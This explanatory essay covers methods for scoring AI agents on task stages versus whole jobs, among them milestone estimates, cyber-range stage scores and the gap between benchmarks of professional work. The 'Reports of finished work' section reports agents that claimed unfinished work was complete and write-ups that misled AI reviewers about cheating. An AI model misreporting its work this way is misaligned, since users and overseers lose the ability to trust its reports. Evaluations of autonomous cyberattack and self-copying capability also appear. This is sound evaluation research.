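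In February 2026, his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant rate, because a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that it was wrong. Hamilton replaced t ÷ T in the exponent with (t ÷ T)^k. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. In METR's newer data, which included Claude Opus 4.5, k was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37, which gives a success rate of 22% at 12 hours and fits the human results much better than a constant rate does.

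*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve steps. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent's success rate is T ÷ (T + t). The table shows what the three rules predict for an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Difficulty rating |
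|---|---|---|---|
| Task length for 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Task length for 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on two-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

The rules differ most at 99%, where the data help least. The more flexible version of the difficulty curve that METR uses fits its results slightly better than Hamilton's curve does, but gives 99% lengths about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, and he concludes that nobody really knows how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed 99% of the time. This matters because a lot of useful work requires at least that much reliability.

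It's also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they go. The curves come from comparing success on short tasks with success on long ones, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. If an agent fails quickly on some kinds of task and hardly ever on others, the combined failure rate will fall with length even if the rate for each kind is constant. And if long tasks are harder, an agent may fail an eight-hour task because of one step it could never have done, in which case the claim that it can do every step is false. Telling this apart from hundreds of small risks adding up requires looking at where in the task agents fail, because success rates by length could look the same in both cases.

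## Agent evaluations that score stages and full runs

An evaluator can find where an agent fails on a long task by scoring the task's stages as well as its final result. Evaluators can also use stage scores in place of full runs when an agent succeeds so rarely that full runs give almost no information.

### The milestone method

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could copy itself to another computer without help. Even a success rate of one in 400 might be worrying, because the model could try many times. But if the company tries 100 full runs, it has a 78% chance of seeing no successes.

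Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this problem in 2024. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the method and test it. It has four steps:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, start the agent from a state in which all the earlier milestones are already complete.
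3. Repeat this many times, and record how often the agent reaches the milestone.
4. Multiply these conditional success rates.

If the model's task has two milestones and it reaches each one 5% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the company should see about five successes at each. The standard error of the resulting estimate of the overall rate is about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for 100 full runs. If each milestone takes half the work of a full run, the two methods take about the same amount of work. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the milestone method's assumptions hold, its estimate is never noisier than one from the same number of full runs.

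An agent may never reach some milestones, so Phuong and colleagues had an expert help the model in those cases. The model proposes several actions at each step, and the expert takes the first useful one in order of the model's own preference. The further down the list the expert has to go, the lower the estimated success rate. But the estimate halves even when the expert takes the model's first choice. In one test, an agent had to keep doubling a number through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight halvings would produce.

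### Why the estimates were too low

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten short tasks with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, the success rate fell within the estimate's confidence interval on all but one task.

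When they graded only the final answer, the success rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analysing food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 38% | 48% |
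| Writing number-sequence programs | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Calculating with a marathon runner's pace | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Editing a script twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Two of the seven, the number-sequence and marathon results, are weak evidence because they were less than two points above their intervals, and a rate from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. But on the first four tasks in the table, the estimates were 16 to 40 points too low.

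The method counts only one route to the answer, so it can underestimate how often an agent succeeds. In the scavenger hunt, the success rate was 33 percentage points higher when the agent didn't have to pass every milestone in order. Some of the extra successes may have come from a different route, and others from agents that submitted an intermediate answer incorrectly but still finished the task. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, so the estimates could be even less accurate for a task such as fixing several bugs, which an agent can do in any order. Underestimates are a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities.

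The estimate also depends on the state the agent starts from. Only seven of the 100 attempts at the script-editing task reached the first milestone, and the work in those seven was poor. When the agent continued from that work, its estimated overall success rate was 0.1%. When it continued from a solution written by a person, the estimate was 4.3%. The success rate in full runs with the same strict grading was 1%, so the first estimate was too low and the second too high.

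### Correct inputs in the fruit-fly pipeline

Starting every stage from correct inputs can be very misleading in a long task, as the seven-stage fruit-fly analysis by Horstmann and colleagues shows. The table gives the number of passes in three attempts for each stage, both alone and within full runs in which the agents had instructions for every stage.

| Stage | Claude Opus 4.6, alone | Claude Opus 4.6, full run | GPT-5.4, alone | GPT-5.4, full run |
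|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning the flies' paths | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Locating points on the body | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising walking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Final statistical test | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three stages in the table are the most informative because the researchers graded them independently of the agent's earlier results. Passes fell from 16 out of 18 to 5 out of 18 when these stages were part of a larger job, and inherited errors can't be the reason. The drop occurred partly because the agents submitted files in the wrong format.

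The final stage does depend on everything before it. Horstmann and colleagues therefore reran the agents' programs from the full runs, first with correct fly tracking and then with all the earlier results corrected. The next table shows the average share of ten genetic fly lines for which the final stage gave the right results.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | 47% | 30% |
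| Full run with correct tracking | 53% | 33% |
| Full run with all earlier results correct | 93% | 83% |
| Final stage alone | 100% | 73% |

This is a general way to tell inherited errors from a lost skill. The improvement from correcting all the inputs shows how much the earlier stages' errors lowered the score. If the score is still lower than on the stage alone, that suggests the agent did the stage itself less well during the full run. GPT-5.4 has no such shortfall. Claude's is seven points, which Horstmann and colleagues attribute partly to weaknesses in its final-stage program. But seven points is only two wrong fly lines in one of three runs, so the evidence for a lost skill at this stage is weak.

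Correcting the tracking alone made little difference, but bad tracking could still have done harm, because repairing one stage may change nothing when several are wrong. To learn whether bad tracking is enough to ruin the result, the researchers would have to make everything correct except the tracking.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) takes this opposite approach by planting a fault in a message between stages. It cites earlier work in which systems with feedback neutralised many of the faults that ruined strictly linear ones. As its title indicates, the paper argues that recovery depends on whether a later stage can work out the damaged result again. So an inherited error doesn't fully excuse an agent that had the means to notice and repair it but didn't, and this is also a failure of joining.

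Horstmann and colleagues also tested whether the agents failed because they didn't know what the stages were. In half of the full runs, they gave the agents only the data and the final goal. These agents merged stages or replaced them with cruder ones. But agents given instructions for all seven stages did no better on the final result, so knowing how to divide the task was not the main obstacle. Across all twelve runs, the agents detected only one of 48 significant effects.

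### Stage scores in cybersecurity tests

Cybersecurity evaluators often score stages because so many attempts used to fail. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 problems from security competitions, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of text. Agents attempted each problem both without guidance and with a series of questions about intermediate steps. The last question was the same as the original problem, so success rates on it can be compared with and without guidance.

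| Model | Whole problem, unguided | Whole problem, guided | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

GPT-4o solved only two more problems with guidance, and Claude solved one fewer, although the questions should have helped a lot if the agents had lacked only a plan. With a single attempt at each problem, these differences could easily be chance. The limits also differed, since an agent had 15 turns for an unguided problem but five for each subtask. The model with the best subtask score, o1-preview, solved only four whole problems, which suggests that it mostly got credit for easier steps.

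The questions could also give away answers. In one example, GPT-4o missed the second of five subtasks, but the third question contained the answer, and the model went on to solve the whole problem. By 2026, Anthropic's best models had reached 100% on Cybench, and the company considered the benchmark too easy to be informative.

Newer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ranges with three objectives that an agent has to reach in order, and scored all three in the same run. The model Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Depending on the model, between 24.5% and 47.0% of runs that reached the first objective did not reach all three.

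Kimi-K3 did better at each later stage than at the first, counting only the runs that got that far. Of the runs in which it reached the first objective, 87% also reached the second, and 87% of those reached the third. The other three models also did better on average at the later stages, perhaps because the runs that got past the first stage tended to be on easier ranges. The total falls over any sequence of imperfect stages, so the drop doesn't show that the later stages are weaker. The later stages also weren't tested separately, so there is no claim about the parts that the result could contradict.

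In another comparison, the three stages stayed the same, but the number of visible machines in the network rose from about seven to about 50. Kimi-K3's success rate on the whole task fell from 60.8% to 50.2%. The extra machines weren't part of any stage, so testing the stages separately could have missed this drop.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored two stages of a cyberattack on separate sets of tasks. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, solved 16.1% of the tasks on breaking into web applications and 31.7% of those on spreading through a network afterwards. With hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. An attacker may need only one way in, so finding 16.1% of the weaknesses could be enough to get into far more than 16.1% of networks. The product of the first two rates, about 5%, is therefore not a sound estimate of the share of full attacks the system would complete.

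The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores both steps and full runs on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps. The same model failed a second simulation, meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

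A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the second range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrower tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. The narrower tasks aren't steps of the range, so the models' success on them doesn't contradict their frequent failures on the range, which was harder.

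By December, AISI had a range with stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range had no deliberately planted route along which to place milestones, so the milestone method would have been hard to use.

### Basic skills and their use by agents

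Two models with similar test scores may differ in how well they use their skills during a job. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 15 models. It started with scores for seven basic skills, such as reasoning and selecting relevant information, then scored the models on seven things an agent has to do during a job, such as keeping track of the situation, choosing the next action and recovering from mistakes. These agent scores came from 1,451 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks for a bank.

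Guo and colleagues predicted each model's overall agent score from its basic skills, using a formula fitted only to models from other companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8, which was 13.7 points below its predicted score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7, which was 8.0 points above its predicted score. The predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, so many of the smaller gaps may mean little.

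Even Fable's gap may come partly from the formula. Fable beat Claude Sonnet 5 on six of the seven basic skills, but the formula predicted a lower score for Fable. The formula was fitted to models from other companies. Among those, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best at judging its own answers but did badly as an agent, so the formula may have wrongly treated that skill as a disadvantage. That would lower Fable's predicted score, because Fable had the highest score of all for that skill.

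Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gemini, Fable and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 continued from the same saved points in 18 tasks. Repeated rule-breaking was most common in Gemini, less common in GLM and only occasional in Fable. The models' own earlier mistakes can't explain the difference because they shared the same starting points, just as correct inputs ruled out earlier mistakes in the fly pipeline. A general instruction to check the requirements before acting didn't change the order.

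Scoring below a prediction is still a weaker result than breaking the Fréchet bound. It means a model did worse than expected, based on how other models with similar skills performed. The basic tests also weren't parts of the banking tasks, and the study covers only one kind of work.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to compare claims about the parts with results on the whole could proceed in this order:

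1. **Define success.** Before any runs, list the stages, decide which ones the whole really requires, and settle how to grade them.
2. **Run the whole task.** Grade the final result, and score the stages afterwards from records of the same runs. Asking the agent to report at every milestone could change the task.
3. **Test each stage alone.** Start from correct inputs, and allow the same tools and about as much time as the agent would have for that stage in a full run.
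4. **Correct the inputs.** If a stage passes alone but fails in full runs, repeat it within those runs with correct inputs. If that helps, put the agent's own earlier results back one stage at a time to see which of them are enough to cause the failure.
5. **Estimate rare successes.** If full runs never succeed, use the milestone method and present the result as an estimate for one route. Try both human-written starting points and the agent's own work, because the answers may differ greatly.

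The results can then separate several explanations that a failed run would leave mixed together.

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A stage fails even when tested alone | The claim about that part is false, unless the test is faulty |
| A stage passes alone and fails in the full run, but passes there with correct inputs | The agent has the skill, and earlier errors are spoiling its work |
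| A stage passes alone but fails in the full run even with correct inputs | The agent is losing the skill or applying less effort in the longer job |
| Every stage passes in the full run, but the final result is wrong | The joining failed, the list of stages is incomplete, or the grading is wrong |
| The final result is right although a stage failed | The stage is unnecessary, the agent recovered, or the stage's test is faulty |
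| The agent never reaches a stage | The full run provides no evidence about that stage |

If earlier errors are spoiling the hospital agent's work, the earlier stages need fixing or checking. If the agent works less skillfully or puts in less effort during the longer job, running the affected stage separately may help.

Any of these patterns can appear by chance in a small sample. If a stage has the same success rate alone and in the full run, the chance of seeing three passes alone and three failures in the full run is at most 1 in 64. Such a result is fairly strong evidence of a difference if the evaluator chose the stage in advance, but weaker if the evaluator compared ten stages and picked the worst.

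## Test scores compared with whole jobs

Most buyers can't run a staged evaluation, so they rely on published scores. These usually come from organisations that tested different work and graded it differently, so a high score on separate tasks and a low score on whole jobs can both be accurate.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from October 2025 gave very different impressions of how much professional work AI could do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band, from people in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

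*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, video production and game development. The agents received the client's brief and files, and human graders compared the results with what a paid professional had produced. The best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

Those two results came from different systems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was later tested on both benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the model matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it succeeded on 6.3% of the freelance projects.

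The product rule and the Fréchet bound can help show whether the freelance projects' greater length could explain the gap, though neither strictly applies because the projects aren't made of GDPval tasks. The 220 GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 9.5 hours each, and the freelance projects took 28.9 hours, about three times as long. A model that succeeds on 84.9% of tasks should complete three in a row 61% of the time if its errors are independent, and at least 55% of the time whatever their pattern. The product rule would give 6.3% only if a project contained 17 such tasks, or about 160 hours of work.

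The projects also provide evidence against length as the explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall on projects that take people longer, although it did on GDPval. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding jobs in minutes that take people a long time.

### What explains the gap

The kind of work is probably the biggest cause of the gap. GDPval draws on well-paid occupations whose work is mainly digital, and many of its tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The Remote Labor Index contains much more design, 3D modelling, audio and video. Its few successes in 2025 included some audio and image work, as well as report writing and interactive charts, which are much closer to GDPval's tasks. GPT-5.5's results for each kind of project would show how much of the gap comes from the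 kind of work.

The grading standard is a less likely explanation, since both benchmarks compare the agent's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index may even be more lenient on quality. Work slightly less polished than the professional's can still pass if it meets the brief and a reasonable client would accept it, while on GDPval slightly worse work loses. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the professional's.

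Graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index and 71% of the time on GDPval. Nearly every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index failed, and two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that the freelance projects were easier to grade reliably. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

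Agents delivered faulty files on both benchmarks. In the 2025 freelance results, 17.6% of submissions had problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 35.7% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. On GDPval, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check how its pages looked. That and other changes to the instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. For the later freelance tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project, so a lack of tools or time probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.5's failures, though poor skill at using the applications might.

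GDPval's tasks also come with unusually full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. The freelance briefs also contained enough information to do the work, so the level of detail in the instructions probably explains little of the difference between the two benchmarks. But both may overestimate how well a model would do for a client who doesn't yet know exactly what to ask for.

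GPT-5.5's 6.3% on the freelance projects is therefore weak evidence against its 84.9% on GDPval, but much stronger evidence against using the GDPval score to estimate how much professional work the model can do. It also counts against OpenAI's broader claim, in its announcement, that users can hand over untidy jobs with several parts and rely on the model to plan them and check the results. That claim is about joining the parts of a job, and for most of these projects either it was false or the model lacked a skill the project required. To find out which, someone would have to score the individual stages of the projects.

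### The time it takes to check the work

A task score also leaves out the work needed before someone can use the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produced its GDPval work 90 times as fast as a professional. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review each result, and about 404 minutes to do the task from scratch if the result wasn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything.

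If the model's work had been good enough 84.9% of the time, the process would have been about 2.3 times as fast. Even perfect work would have made it only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have had to review it. These estimates may be too low, since experts get quicker at reviewing and can often repair a bad result instead of starting again.

However, the calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. That is roughly 2% of all its work. Someone who used 20 such results without checking them would have about a 30% chance of at least one catastrophic mistake, if the errors were independent.

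### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In software, the whole job is usually to write a change that a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, are willing to merge. Automated tests check only part of this, whether the program behaves as the tests require.

SWE-Bench Pro uses automated tests to grade fixes for real software problems. FrontierCode, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. The SWE-Bench Pro scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and the FrontierCode scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

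| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 64.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 60.6% | 47.5% |

Both models did worse when the standard was a maintainer's approval. But the benchmarks contain different tasks, and Fable's score differs by 11 points between two versions of FrontierCode, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from the stricter standard. A better experiment would be to run the tests on one set of changes and ask maintainers which of those same changes they would merge.

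For FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated tidying and not create unnecessary test files. These instructions suggest what maintainers want besides code that passes the tests. A change can violate any of these instructions and still pass every automated test. If it does, the model may have done every part that was tested, and the mistake was to treat the tests as a complete list of the parts.

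### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A research idea is one part of a project, and reviewers often have to judge it before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgments predict the quality of the finished project. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea for a project on language models, which came from either a human expert or a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers couldn't substantially change the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

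| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

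People carried out all the ideas, so the model's engineering can't have caused the fall. The researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them than the other group spent on theirs (94 hours against 113), which might have hurt the results a little. But reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for following the idea closely. The most likely of the five explanations for the mismatch is therefore inflated part scores, meaning that the ideas were rated too highly on paper.

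Reviewers weren't very good at judging the human ideas in advance either. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the experiment. The average score for human ideas changed little on three of the four measures, but an average can be accurate even when the scores of individual ideas predict little.

### Reports of finished work

An agent's report on its own work is often the first thing its user reads, and sometimes the only thing.

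When an agent reports that a job is finished, it makes a claim about the whole job, which the user can check against the parts listed in the instructions. This is much easier than testing a claim about reliability, because the report concerns a single run. If the user asked for eight experiments and the agent did six, the report is false, and showing this doesn't require hundreds of runs or an assumption about how errors are related.

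*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes many such cases. It draws mainly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left some of the work undone but claimed to have finished. In one research project, it skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. The problem was less severe with Opus 4.6.

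If the author then asked whether the model had followed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't. This answer contradicts the first report, so a user can sometimes expose a false report by asking the same question, without inspecting the work. It also makes it less likely that the model couldn't tell what was missing, although it may not have checked until someone asked.

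This account comes from one person, who often left the models to work alone on very difficult tasks that were hard to check, which probably made the problem more common. It therefore can't show how often ordinary users receive false reports. OpenAI has measured a related problem, misleading claims about what the model could do rather than what it had done, and found them in 4.2% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

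The Remote Labor Index provides some measurements of a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent to criticise each result before submission. It also built an automated judge to replace the human graders. The judge's threshold was set so that it accepted about as many projects from earlier models as people did, but it accepted far too many from newer models.

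| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 43 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 45 of 240 |

The judge accepted 43 projects from GPT-5.5 and 45 from Opus. Even if these included every project that people accepted, people rejected at least 28 of the 43 and at least 25 of the 45. For both models, most of the judge's acceptances were wrong.

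In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current agents are poor at using 3D software. Redwood Research similarly found that an agent's write-up could convince an AI reviewer that the agent had accomplished something it hadn't. A reviewer was much more likely to catch cheating if its instructions described what kind to look for.

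### How quickly a mismatch goes out of date

One could object that these failures come from models that have already been replaced. Success on the Remote Labor Index has risen very quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's tests. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 17.9%. By November, Anthropic's newest model had reached 41.3%, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is about 99 projects, whereas the figure thirteen months earlier was six.

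Anyone who now used the original 2.5% to argue that AI can't do whole jobs would be badly wrong. The ideation study is even older, since it used a model from 2024. Redwood Research gave a 70% chance that the behaviour it complained about would be much less of a problem within a year, but it was less hopeful about work on which even human experts disagree.

A mismatch between a model's test scores and its results on whole jobs still applies to that model even if another model does better. If a company advertised GPT-5.5 as able to complete freelance projects like these, Fable 5.2's success doesn't make that claim true. Some of the improvement also came from better ways of running the models. The Center for AI Safety reports that adding the critic improved results, so agents may complete more projects without getting better at the separate tasks.

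Scores on separate tasks are also a poor guide to how well the newest models do whole jobs. Artificial Analysis runs the GDPval tasks and rates models by comparing their work in pairs, much as chess players earn ratings by playing each other. It rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 and Fable 5.2 at 1,830. At those ratings, Opus should win about 55% of comparisons between them, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole jobs, Anthropic reports 21.3% for Opus, about half of Fable's 41.3%.

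## How people judge parts and wholes: experiments and surveys

People's estimates of probabilities and durations often fail the same checks as claims about AI systems.

### The conjunction fallacy

The simplest check is the ceiling on the whole. Two things can't both be true more often than either one is true.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked the students which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

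Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how likely it is. She sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit. When the question described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Misreading explains at most some of the errors. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. But 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely when the wording was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".

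Experts did no better. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. In one case, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but hardly ever causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the common and rare symptoms together above the rare one alone.

Professional forecasters made a similar error in 1982. One group's average probability for a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983 was 0.14%. Another group's average for both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break was 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but at least one of the averages must be wrong.

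How often people fail depends heavily on the wording. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them wrongly gave a higher figure for the second. When students instead estimated the number of men out of 100, the error rate fell to 25%, and when they also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55, it fell to 11%. Students given different versions presumably knew about the same amount about heart disease, so a failure may show only that someone didn't notice how two questions were related.

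### Probabilities that add up to too much

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing an event's components, which they call unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability, and listing the alternatives tends to lower it. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them pay more attention to known ones.

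Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 52 doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). The doctors read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
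| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Someone who sold a ticket paying $1 on each outcome at these prices would collect $1.64 and pay out $1. We also know that the estimates were too high, because all four averages were above the rates in the medical literature.

When medical students judged the same patient's chances of surviving his stay in hospital or dying during it, their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply exaggerating whatever they were asked about. When there are only two possibilities, naming one brings the other to mind, but the doctors had four and seem to have neglected the three that the question didn't mention.

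Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, describe an experiment in which people gave "death due to disease" a lower probability when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease". Participants may have focused on the listed diseases, which are not the first that most people think of. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some totals that were too low and others that were too high.

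### Time estimates for the parts of a project

Durations ought to be easier to judge than probabilities, because they add up. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, showed 54 students three short videos in a row, then asked each student, in one sitting, to estimate the length of each video and of all three together. On average, the three separate estimates added up to about 10% more than the true total, while the estimate for the whole was about 5% too high.

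In a larger experiment, 381 people listened to a song and a news report and filled in a questionnaire. They overestimated the combined length of these parts by about 19% and underestimated the whole session by about 15%, although the session also included time for instructions. One likely reason is that people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. But a third experiment, with 59 students, found no difference between the summed estimates for the parts and the estimate for the whole.

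Planners make similar errors about future work. As Roy and colleagues report, Forsyth and Burt found that adding up separate estimates helped when people would otherwise have underestimated a task, but produced overestimates when their estimate for the whole was about right. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't tell a planner which figure to use. (In a real project, the parts can also legitimately add up to more than the whole if people work on several at once.)

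Mentioning the parts of a task can change people's estimates for the whole. In an experiment by Kruger and Evans, people expected their Christmas shopping to take longer if they first listed everyone they had to buy for. But Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that students gave shorter estimates for formatting a document when the question mentioned adding italics and bold, which are quick to do. Listing only the easy steps could therefore make a planner's estimate worse than listing none.

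### When machines will do every task and every occupation

AI researchers' forecasts contain a much larger mismatch. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

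The date for machines doing every occupation should not be later than the date for their doing every task. If an occupation is one large task, "every task" already includes it. If it is a collection of smaller tasks, "every task" also includes the planning and coordination that people do to join them, so a machine that could do only the separate pieces would not yet meet that standard. Occupations could come first, since some tasks don't belong to any occupation.

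The same gap appeared in two earlier surveys, including the one from 2016 in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

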